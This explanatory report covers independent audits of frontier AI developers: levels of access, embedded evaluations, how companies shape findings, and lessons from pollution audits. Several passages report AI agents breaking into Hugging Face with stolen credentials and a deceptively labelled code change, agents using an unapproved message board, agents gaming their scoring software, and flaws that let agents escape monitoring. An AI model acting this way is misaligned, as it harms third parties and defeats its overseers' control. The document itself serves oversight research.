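# How audit design affects what outside evaluators can discover about AI developers

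## What an outside evaluation of an AI developer involves

An outside evaluation of an AI developer is an examination of the company or its models by people who do not work for it. These evaluations focus on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) and the few companies that build it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models before release and usually summarise the results in a document called a "system card". Outside evaluators can check that work or look for problems the company did not look for.

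*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a full audit as one in which independent experts with deep access to non-public information verify the developer's claims about safety and security and assess its systems and practices against relevant standards. Few evaluations come close to this. Most still rely on public information and products that anyone can use, and when a developer does give evaluators more access, it has considerable influence over the timing, the scope and what is published afterwards.

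### Who the evaluators are and what they examine

The field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to an estimate in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. One of the best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that studies what models can do without human help and whether their developers could lose control of them. METR lists 15 reports on particular models, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. It wrote 12 of them in partnership with a developer. The other three cover the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR tested without the companies' involvement. METR takes no payment for this work, though developers have given it free use of their models.

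Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer to pursue goals nobody intended. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the evaluators' industry group. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments have their own evaluators, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and commercial firms have begun to enter the field.

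An evaluator may examine the model by giving it questions or scenarios and analysing its responses. This can be done to learn what the model is capable of, such as breaking into a computer network, or to catch bad behaviour, such as lying or doing things no one assigned. The evaluator may also examine the safeguards around the model: the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, the software that monitors AI agents at work, and the "sandbox", a sealed computing environment meant to confine them. Or the evaluator may examine the company's conduct, for instance whether staff act on the monitoring software's alerts.

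A good result on one of these is weak evidence about the others. For example, a model can behave well in every test at a company where nobody reads the alerts. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for conclusions that judge the risk of a whole organisation from one component.

### Where the evidence comes from

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) divides an evaluator's possible evidence into three sources: infrastructure, personnel and documents. Infrastructure means the developer's working computer systems. An evaluator with access to them can try to get a forbidden action past the software that monitors the company's own AI agents. For evidence from personnel, an evaluator might interview the engineer who handles the alerts and ask what happened after the last ten. The evaluator can then check the engineer's account against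 documents, including incident reports and logs of what the agents did.

Records, interviews and tests work best together. A log may show that an alert went off and no one followed up, but evaluators need to interview staff to learn why, and run a test to learn whether a cleverer attack would also trigger the alert.

For the model itself, evaluators distinguish three depths of access:

- Black-box access covers inputs and outputs only. The evaluator types something in and reads what comes back.
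- Grey-box access adds some further information, such as the probabilities that the model assigned to the words it might have produced.
- White-box access extends to the model's internal workings.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues for white-box access, the deepest of these levels. Black-box tests can show that a model does something, but looking inside may reveal why, and an explanation gives firmer grounds for trusting the model in untested situations. These labels describe access only to the model, so an evaluator could have complete white-box access and never see an incident report.

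Three other terms recur in agreements between developers and evaluators. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved at a particular moment in its training. One model has many checkpoints, which may behave differently. The scope of an evaluation is the set of questions, systems, models and dates that the evaluator may examine. Notice is how far in advance the company learns of a visit or test. In ordinary testing before a release, the developer sets the date and the evaluator gets little notice. A policy head at the evaluator Palisade Research told NPR that outsiders often hear only 10 to 14 days ahead.

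### From the finished model to the inside of the company

For several years, the standard evaluation began shortly before a release, when the developer let the evaluator query a nearly finished checkpoint through an API, the interface by which outside software sends a model requests and receives replies. The evaluator ran its tests and handed over a written report, often in a hurry. According to a disclosure that NPR cites, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model in 2026. SecureBio cut down its plans and got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

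More days would not have cured the deeper trouble. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) sets out three objections to testing only the final checkpoint:

- Some of the worst risks may arise while the company is using a model internally, long before the public can.
- Many risks depend on the procedures and controls around a model as much as on the model.
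- Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may behave differently when they do.

Testing earlier and more often would help evaluators learn more about a model. UK AISI suggests running tests whenever a model in training passes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after release when it gains new tools or changes in other major ways. But an evaluator can't learn whether anyone at the company reads its alerts by running more tests through an API.

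Access began to widen in early 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' raw "chains of thought", the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks red-teaming (deliberately attacking to find flaws) part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. The employee found several vulnerabilities that Anthropic had not known about.

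Charnock and colleagues count this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. In an embedded assessment, outsiders work inside the developer, usually at its offices, with roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as comparable employees. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, carried out the second, spending six days on site at OpenAI after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Both assessments were small. In the first, one person working for three weeks showed that the arrangement can work and can find real faults, but could not establish that the rest of Anthropic's monitoring was sound. Inspectors in other industries have worked on site for much longer, including at nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

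### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay arguing that AI companies should slow the rate at which their models become more capable. As a first step, he proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). Anthropic would do this whether or not its rivals did. Amodei also wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control" (Reuters, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

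Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, then made the same promise of employee-like access, and OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed support in general terms. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Nadella also cautioned against letting a handful of entities control the oversight.

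A broader and weaker commitment followed on 29 September, when President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The voluntary, one-page document lists four layers of control for companies to adopt: technical controls inside the company, an internal team to check that they work, an outside evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from the other layers.

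The third layer is the audit clause, under which each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The accord leaves the companies to develop standards among themselves in regular meetings.

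The two promises would let an evaluator see quite different things. Employee-like access is broad, and "ongoing" rules out a single visit. The accord's clause is narrower, covering whether existing controls work as their designers intended. A developer could plausibly satisfy it with a short review of documents that the developer itself chose.

The law adds little to this so far. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits the companies that sign it to independent external model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues also cite an Illinois measure, SB 315, that requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with it. Neither gives outsiders a general right to work inside a developer.

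### What the signatories had put in place by December 2026

Anthropic moved first, naming the consulting firm Accenture as a partner in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged that many details were still open and that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

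The more substantial step came on 15 October, when Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access, intended to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

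METR's position is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is here, reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Second-tier evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic may redact parts of the text and the evaluator may dispute those redactions in public.
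- The third tier combines similar publication rights with employee-like access.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed three weeks later and examined how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely. For this assessment, though, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, a broader power than the "narrowly defined" redactions it had described in October, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had seen that evidence, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

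Anthropic also still chooses who evaluates what. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that, days before Amodei's essay, the company declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing.

Among the other signatories, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The position of Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI is less clear. All four accepted the accord's audit clause, and Google and Meta had opened internal models to METR in the spring. But Charnock and colleagues' list of chief executives who had committed to hosting embedded assessments included only those of Anthropic and OpenAI. The other four may have arranged outside reviews since then without much publicity.

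### The steps of an audit

An audit follows roughly the same steps whatever the level of access. The steps overlap in practice, and evaluators may return to an earlier one if they find something unexpected late in the audit.

1. Agree the terms. The developer and the evaluator settle the scope, the access rights, the handling of secrets and the legal protections for both sides. This is also the time to agree who may publish what.
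2. Set the timing. The developer may invite evaluators when it likes, or the two sides may fix regular dates or let a serious incident trigger a visit. The evaluator may also have the right to arrive unannounced. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, because the models and the systems around them change so fast.
3. Observe. Evaluators watch people do their ordinary work, sit in on meetings and ask questions.
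4. Sample the records. No one can read every log of every agent, so the evaluators select some, and they need a way to find out whether the set they are choosing from is complete.
5. Test. They run their own experiments on the model and its safeguards instead of relying on the developer's results.
6. Report. The developer usually sees a draft, corrects errors and asks for redactions. What the public then gets can range from a bare statement that a review took place to a detailed account of the evidence.
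7. Judge. A board member, regulator or outside reader has to decide how much the findings support. The date matters here as well as the content: Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment, once the company changes the model or the software around it.

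## How an audited company can shape what is found

An evaluator can get every fact right and still misjudge a company. Suppose a developer runs six internal AI systems and shows the evaluator only the one with the best controls. Everything the evaluator writes about that system may be true, but readers will learn nothing about the other five.

Managed disclosure occurs when the audited company controls evidence, timing, people or test conditions, so that what evaluators see may be accurate but unrepresentative. As used here, the term has no legal meaning and doesn't imply intent to deceive. A company may show its best system because it is the easiest to demonstrate, or withhold a document because its lawyers are cautious. Fabrication, such as forging a model's responses, is a separate problem because the evidence itself is false.

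Evaluators can rarely prove that a company intended to shape what they found. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" for audits, ranging from a review of one system over a few weeks to continuous verification of the whole company. Audits at the lower two levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. The higher two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Evaluators can therefore usually only ask what the company controlled, whether it had an ordinary reason to control it, and what evidence was missing as a result.

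### Choosing the moment

A company can first influence the findings before the evaluator arrives, when the two sides decide whether and when to hold an evaluation. Many reviews are ad hoc, meaning the parties agree to each one separately and commit to no others. METR's red-teaming of Anthropic's monitoring in March worked this way. Charnock and colleagues warn that developers may be more willing to commission such reviews when they expect favourable findings. If so, the reviews will make a company look better than it usually is, even when each one is accurate.

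Scheduling audits at regular dates would stop the company from choosing when it is reviewed, but would also give it time to tidy its files and prepare its staff. Certain events could trigger a review instead, such as the failure of a safety control or a jump in a model's capabilities. But many of these events are visible only from inside the company, so the evaluator would have to rely on the company to report them.

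A company can have good reasons to want a say over dates. It may need to vet the evaluators, set up laptops for them and find staff to supervise them. Ad hoc reviews are also the easiest way to try out a new kind of assessment. If a company asks for a delay, the evaluator can ask what changed between the date they requested and the date they got. A week's delay to issue laptops is unremarkable, but if engineers replaced the monitoring software during that week, the evaluator never saw the version that had been protecting the company until then.

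### Narrowing the question

A company can also shape what investigators find by setting the scope, as OpenAI did for the investigation after the Hugging Face attack. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that 7 to 13 July was "the period OpenAI defined as in-scope". On the forum LessWrong, one reader of the report complained that the agents' activity had started before that week and continued after it. The reader also wrote that the investigators could answer only seven listed questions, which did not include whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern.

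The report was unflattering despite its narrow scope. In that one week, the investigators found about 1,200 agents using an unapproved message board. They also found agents working for days on ways to trick the software that scored them. But readers can't tell from the report whether that week was unusual.

The investigators also could not query the model behind most of the activity. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had attacked another company, but it also ruled out experiments that might have explained the attack. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved in serious incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

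Companies can narrow an audit's scope without meaning to. Brundage and colleagues point out that it is easy to audit whatever is most legible instead of whatever is riskiest. For example, a public chatbot probably has good documentation and a team used to explaining it, while an internal tool may have much broader permissions and nobody assigned to explain it to auditors.

Security can also justify limits, since evaluators who stray from the agreed subject may learn trade secrets they don't need to know. A limit that protects a particular secret is fairly easy to accept, but limits on dates or questions are harder to defend on security grounds, and the evaluator should ask the company to explain them.

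### Supplying a copy of the system

Remote evaluators may have to test a model in an environment the company has built for them. The environment may contain the right checkpoint, but the model's behaviour also depends on its instructions, input and output filters, tools, and the point at which monitoring software raises an alert. Any of these may differ from the live system. They may also change a week later, which Brundage and colleagues call "configuration drift".

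An accurate copy of a live system is hard to make, even for a company that wants one. In March, METR found that changing a single environment variable (a setting that a program reads from the computer it runs on) caused Anthropic's live system to mislabel the activity of its internal agents. Anthropic's monitoring software was then much less likely to check it. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that the flaw was "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Engineers building a copy could easily have left the flaw out, because they didn't know it was there.

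Still, companies have sound reasons to keep outsiders away from live systems. A test may set off false alarms or interrupt people's work, and remote access gives thieves another set of credentials to steal. The company can tag the evaluator's activity so that staff know which alerts to ignore, and having evaluators work on site reduces the risk of stolen credentials. A company that still prefers to provide a copy could let evaluators compare the copy's settings with the live system's, and would have little to lose if the two match.

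### Selecting documents

Even a company with nothing to hide has to select which documents evaluators read, because someone there must first gather the documents, check them for personal data and remove whatever falls outside the audit's scope.

Legal risk gives staff another reason to withhold information. Charnock and colleagues cite the bank Capital One, which a US federal court ordered to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A lawyer who remembers that case may advise against giving evaluators an incident report because it could end up in court. If the company follows that advice, the evaluators won't learn about the incident, even if the lawyer didn't intend to mislead them.

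Developers can also cherry-pick their best test runs, as *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes. If evaluators keep access to the same version of a model, they can repeat a test and see whether the result holds up.

The investigators at OpenAI found gaps in the data they were analysing, which may well have been accidental. They could address the gaps only because they had asked how the company put the data together. They then requested a more comprehensive set of transcripts, and OpenAI let them return to review more. Drawing a random sample from the original data would not have helped, since the sample would have had the same gaps.

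### Preparing staff

As ordinary preparation for an interview, a manager may tell employees what the evaluation covers and which topics are legally privileged. Rehearsing their answers goes beyond that, as does sending the engineer who handles most of the alerts to another city that week to keep evaluators from interviewing them.

Employees may also hold back without being told to. According to Charnock and colleagues, they may censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels that evaluators can't see. Their reasons can be personal, legal or rooted in the organisation's culture. An evaluator who hears the same careful answer from five people therefore can't conclude that management wrote it.

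Employees sometimes tell outside evaluators about concerns they have never raised with their managers. They can just as easily reveal trade secrets by accident, so a company may ask to escort the evaluators. An escort who keeps evaluators out of unrelated offices protects the company without doing much harm to the audit. If the escort also sits in on every interview, employees will probably say less.

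### Limiting the time

Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues. With so little time, evaluators may miss or overstate a dangerous capability because they can't fix a faulty test and run it again. A hard deadline also discourages them from following up on surprises, which are often their most useful findings.

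The investigators originally had two days on site at OpenAI, which later invited them back twice. The small team still had far too much material to read, so it gave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Readers in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the team had mostly used GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent involved in the incident had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught and reported the problem, but they could not have checked every write-up this closely.

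A tight schedule may have an innocent cause. Long evaluations tie up the developer's staff and can delay a release, and evaluators are also short of people. A company's response to a request for more time may be better evidence of its motives than the original schedule. OpenAI, to its credit, agreed to such a request.

### Editing the report

The developer can shape what is reported one last time when it reviews the draft. A broad redaction clause lets it remove details of an unfixed vulnerability, which protects the public as well as the company, but it also lets the developer remove a conclusion just because it is embarrassing. For the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. Evaluators can partly offset this by stating whether the redactions matter. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote that, except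 where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

An exit clause would let the developer withdraw from an audit before the findings are published. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that such a clause might persuade hesitant companies to take part. But if a company withdrew, the public would learn only that a review had taken place.

### What silence should tell an evaluator

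Any of these routes can leave an evaluator without some piece of evidence. Economists who study voluntary disclosure have examined whether the evaluator should then assume the worst about what is missing.

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that firms have an overriding incentive to disclose the quality of their products, because rational customers will infer the worst if a firm stays silent (as summarised in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, 2026).

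Suppose ten companies each have a different safety score from 1 to 10. Each knows its own score and can either prove it publicly or stay silent, but it can't lie. If all ten stay silent, an outsider will expect each to have the average score, 5.5. The companies with scores of 6 to 10 look better if they publish, so they do. The average among the silent five is now 3, so the companies with 4 and 5 publish too. That leaves scores of 1, 2 and 3, with an average of 2, so the company with a 3 publishes. The company with a 2 follows, because outsiders would otherwise expect its score to be 1.5. Only the worst company is still silent, so outsiders can infer its score. Economists call this process "unravelling".

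The result depends on strong assumptions. Outsiders must know that every company has a score and notice which companies don't disclose theirs. Companies must also be able to prove their scores without much expense or risk, which is often not the case in AI safety. A developer with an excellent result may keep it private because publishing the evidence would reveal how its defences work.

Ronald Dye's 1985 paper drops the assumption that outsiders know the company has evidence. A company with a bad result can then keep quiet and pass for one that never ran the test. Silence still makes outsiders more suspicious, but they can't assume the worst, because some silent companies have nothing to report. Outside evaluators of an AI developer are in a similar position, since they often don't know which tests the company has run.

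### A worked example

Suppose that a model has a 30% chance of having a particular flaw. Its developer has tested for the flaw with a probability of 70%, whether or not the flaw exists. The test always gives the right answer, and the developer publishes only good results. Among 100 such developers, the average outcome would be:

| | Tested | Did not test |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw | 21 (silent) | 9 (silent) |
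| No flaw | 49 (publish) | 21 (silent) |

Of the 51 developers that say nothing, 30 have the flaw, so silence raises the probability of a flaw from 30% to about 59% (30/51). This is a reason to worry, but the other 21 silent developers have a sound model and never ran the test.

If the evaluator can prove that the developer ran the test, the probability of the flaw rises to 100%, because the only silent developers in the "tested" column are the 21 that found it. If the evaluator can prove that the developer did not run the test, the probability falls back to 30%. In both cases the evaluator has learned only whether a result exists, without seeing one.

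If *f* is the probability of a flaw and *t* is the probability that the developer tested for it, the developer's silence raises the probability of a flaw to *f* / (*f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *t*)). When *f* is 30%, silence raises it to 90% if outsiders think that 95% of developers test for the flaw, but only to 35% if they think 20% do. So a company with a flaw to hide benefits when outsiders have little idea how much it tests.

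A complete register of tests is therefore valuable evidence for an evaluator, even if it lists only the date of each test, the checkpoint tested and the question the test was meant to answer.

A register also lets evaluators see when a developer has repeated a test and published only a favorable result. Suppose a flawed model has a 20% chance of passing a test each time. A developer that runs the test five times has about a 67% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.8⁵), and it can publish only that one. If the register lists all five runs, an evaluator will know to ask for the other four.

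Even with a complete register of tests, an evaluator needs to know how demanding each test was. If 30 of 100 models have a flaw, and a lenient test passes half of those and all of the others, 85 models would pass. Fifteen of those would have the flaw, so a model that passes still has about an 18% chance of being flawed.

A register may also discourage testing. Suppose a board will block a release if the estimated chance of a flaw is above 50%, and the estimate before any testing is 30%. A developer that never tests can release its model. If it tests and the register prevents it from hiding the result, it has a 30% chance of finding a flaw and having the release blocked. An agreement that requires a register should therefore also name some tests that the developer has to run.

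### What cooperation gets an evaluator

An evaluator who used this reasoning to treat every gap as concealment would often be wrong, because the theory is about what companies know and withhold, and companies don't know about many of the most important flaws.

During its work at Anthropic, for example, METR found the environment variable and also a bug that left some agents unmonitored when other agents had started them. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. No register would have revealed it, since there was no hidden test to find. The evaluator needed access to the live system and time to understand it, and staff can make it much easier to get that access and understand the system.

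Companies also have their own reasons to want a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues argue that audits can catch problems before they become costly incidents, reassure large customers and provide evidence for use in court. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face incident had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", so it would have benefited from an evaluator who found the weak points beforehand. Audits can also help a careful developer stand out from rivals that make the same claims but spend less on safety.

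But this works only if customers, insurers or governments can tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Otherwise, a superficial audit brings the same publicity for less money. One reader in the LessWrong discussion accused OpenAI of getting credit for an independent investigation without submitting to one.

Repeated dealings give companies another reason to be open. Of the 12 partnership evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, nine covered OpenAI models and five covered Anthropic's, with two covering both. A company that METR caught hiding something could expect harder questions the next time. Roughly, a company gains from hiding a result if the immediate benefit exceeds the later loss from getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If hiding a bad result is worth $10 million and getting caught would cost $50 million, a company that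 cares only about money will hide it whenever the chance of discovery is below 20%. Repeated dealings therefore encourage openness only if the evaluator has a reasonable chance of discovering what the company hides.

An evaluator must also be able to withstand a dispute with the company it audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. METR accepts no payment, but a LessWrong reader noted that, by METR's own estimate, it used about $400,000 worth of AI processing on the Hugging Face investigation, at OpenAI's expense. When only a handful of companies build frontier models, an evaluator may lose more than the company does if they stop working together. Repeated dealings could then make the evaluator more cautious without changing the company's behaviour.

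Some evidence suggests that close cooperation can survive unfavorable findings. METR depended on the cooperation of four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report*. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR still concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge. OpenAI, one of the four, nevertheless let METR work on its premises in July and August.

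For years, companies have hired penetration testers to attack their computer systems as a criminal would, then help fix the weaknesses they find. If a tester treated every access restriction as proof of wrongdoing, the company would soon communicate only through its lawyers.

Cooperation is likely to reveal more when the company doesn't know the answer itself, the two sides expect to keep working together, and the evaluator can publish bad news without losing access. Suspicion is more useful when the company already knows the answer and a bad result would be very damaging, for instance just before a major release. An evaluator may face both situations in the same week, and can work with engineers to find holes in the monitoring software while also checking the register of tests. It helps if the agreement already requires the register from every developer, because then asking for it doesn't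 imply that the evaluator suspects the company.

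## Agreeing who evaluates, who pays and what is in scope

An auditor who depends on a company for future contracts has a reason to be lenient, even without being asked. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from a trial of pollution audits in India.

### The pollution audits of Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution and reports it to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether auditors would report more honestly if the plants no longer chose or paid them.

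The trial ran for two years and covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that funds research on development projects. The 240 plants in the control group went on choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid each auditor a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent agencies to measure the pollution again at a random sample of plants, which they called a "back-check".
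- In the second year, they gave auditors a bonus for accurate reports.

The old system was largely corrupt. Auditors routinely reported emissions just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. They reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particulates, when the real share was about 59%.

Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The plants also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. This drop is modest, roughly equivalent to moving a plant from the 50th percentile to the 42nd, but the researchers achieved it by changing only how the auditors worked.

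Because the changes were introduced together, the trial can't show how much each one contributed, but they probably reinforced each other. Suppose a client is worth $100,000 in future fees, and reporting a violation raises the chance of losing that client by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $40,000 on average. If a back-check has a 10% chance of exposing a false report, and exposure would cost the auditor $200,000, lying costs only $20,000 on average, so an auditor who cares only about money will lie. Once the plant can no longer choose its auditor, honesty costs nothing, and the same 10% chance of exposure is enough to make lying the more expensive choice.

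### Which parts would work for AI

Frontier AI has a handful of developers, compared with hundreds of industrial plants in Gujarat. Gujarat's auditors could do each other's work, but the few dozen AI evaluators have different specialities. Gujarat also had a legal limit for each pollutant, while frontier AI has hardly any agreed limits.

Random assignment is therefore the hardest part to copy, because a lottery might send SecureBio, which studies biological weapons, to test the software that monitors coding agents. But the lottery was only one way to take the choice away from the plant. For AI, an outside body could choose among the two or three evaluators qualified for each subject, and avoid choosing the same one every time.

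Because there are so few developers, each one also matters more to an evaluator. An auditor with 100 equal clients loses 1% of its work if one drops it, while an evaluator that works equally with six developers loses about 17%. But a developer that falls out with METR would struggle to find a replacement with the same reputation. The shortage of evaluators could therefore give the best ones bargaining power, if they are willing to turn down work.

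The central pool would be easier to copy. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, said that companies and governments should pay into a common fund for evaluators. She compared the present system to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop around for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed the idea of a fund.

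A fund would still leave evaluators partly dependent on the developer. Only the developer can give access to its unreleased models, and it usually supplies the computing power for the tests. The agreement would have to fix the amount of computing power beforehand, so that the developer couldn't reduce it after an awkward finding. If developers control the fund's board, they can also still send work to the most lenient evaluator.

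A back-check could work well for tests of a model. A second evaluator would repeat a random sample of the tests, as long as the developer kept the same checkpoint and settings available. Interviews are harder to repeat because staff who have already answered a question will have had time to think about it.

The bonus for accuracy has a narrower use because it requires a right answer to compare the evaluator's finding with. If an evaluator reports that a model refused 480 out of 500 dangerous requests, someone else can recount the refusals. But nobody yet has a similar way to check a claim that the risk of losing control of a model is "very low".

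Gujarat also had a regulator that could penalise plants once auditors reported honestly. An AI developer that receives an honest but unfavourable report may face no penalty. Better rules on how evaluators are appointed and paid would make the report more reliable, but someone with power over the developer would still have to act on it.

### How evaluators get their money now

Some evaluators, such as METR, avoid the problem of fees by refusing them, though METR accepts free use of the companies' models. Its independence from fees is valuable, but it still needs the companies to give it access.

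In a footnote to their report on the Hugging Face attack, Greenblatt and his two co-investigators wrote that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They were concerned that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stood by their substantive conclusions. Their admission is a reason to trust them, but readers can't tell which passages would have been harsher without that concern.

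Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California assemblymember, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators have similar worries and say they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in".

Commercial firms may have more to lose than access. In September 2026, Anthropic chose Accenture to test its models from inside the company. The two were already business partners, and in December 2025 they had announced a joint group to help large businesses adopt Claude, Anthropic's model. Accenture may still do honest and competent work, and it can supply far more staff than a small nonprofit. But a harsh report could damage a business relationship worth much more than the evaluation, so paying for the evaluation from a central pool wouldn't remove the conflict of interest.

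Government evaluators such as UK AISI are funded by taxpayers, so they don't depend on fees from developers. Without legal powers, though, they still need a developer's permission to test its models, as UK AISI found when Anthropic declined to submit one.

### The evaluators' minimum conditions

On the day Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, the evaluators' industry group published an open letter on what such arrangements should include. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), among them the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and staff from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. The letter sets five conditions:

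1. Evaluators must be independent and have full editorial control. Frontier AI companies must not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or offer rewards that depend on what they find.
2. Each company should embed several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should also be able to speak to the company's board without going through management.
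4. Companies must not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that would survive such findings.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for customers' data.

The first condition is strict about ownership but unclear about business ties, because the letter doesn't define "significant". Whether Accenture meets the condition depends on how much the joint business is worth to Accenture and whether the people doing the evaluation have any stake in that business.

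The letter allows a developer to pay its evaluator as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. A developer can comply by paying the same fee whatever the report says, and still hire someone else the next year after a bad report. Gujarat's plants could also switch auditors, since they chose their own. The fourth condition, secure funding, partly closes this gap but doesn't specify where the money should come from.

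Some of the signatories work for organisations that would compete with consulting firms for this work and would benefit from strict rules on business ties. Their argument doesn't depend on that interest, though. A developer can test the argument by asking whether it would accept a report on a rival from a firm that had a joint business with that rival.

The condition about several evaluators could also partly replace Gujarat's back-checks. If METR and another organisation examine the same monitoring software, each has reason to worry that the other will publish something it left out. This only works if their subjects overlap, and developers may prefer to give each evaluator a separate one, which is cheaper but means nobody checks anyone else's work.

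### Who appoints the evaluator under the law

Existing rules mostly let the developer choose its evaluator. Under Illinois's SB 315, the developer hires the third party that audits it each year. It must also publicly describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, according to Charnock and colleagues.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice also appoint their own evaluators. The code requires outside testing but makes exceptions, including for a company that looked for a qualified evaluator early on and couldn't find one.

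California has started to regulate evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws in September 2026, Jefferson Public Radio reported. SB 813 provides for standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to recommend, by November 2026, whether the state should require developers of the most powerful systems to host embedded evaluators and whether it should define an adequate audit.

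Standards and a registry may keep out unqualified evaluators, but they don't change who chooses among the qualified ones. They could make that easier to change later, since a state agency or independent fund would need a list of qualified evaluators before it could assign them.

In the Gujarat experiment, plants in the control group were also legally required to have an audit, and they met that requirement by hiring auditors who reported what suited the plants. A law that only requires AI developers to hire an auditor would recreate that system.

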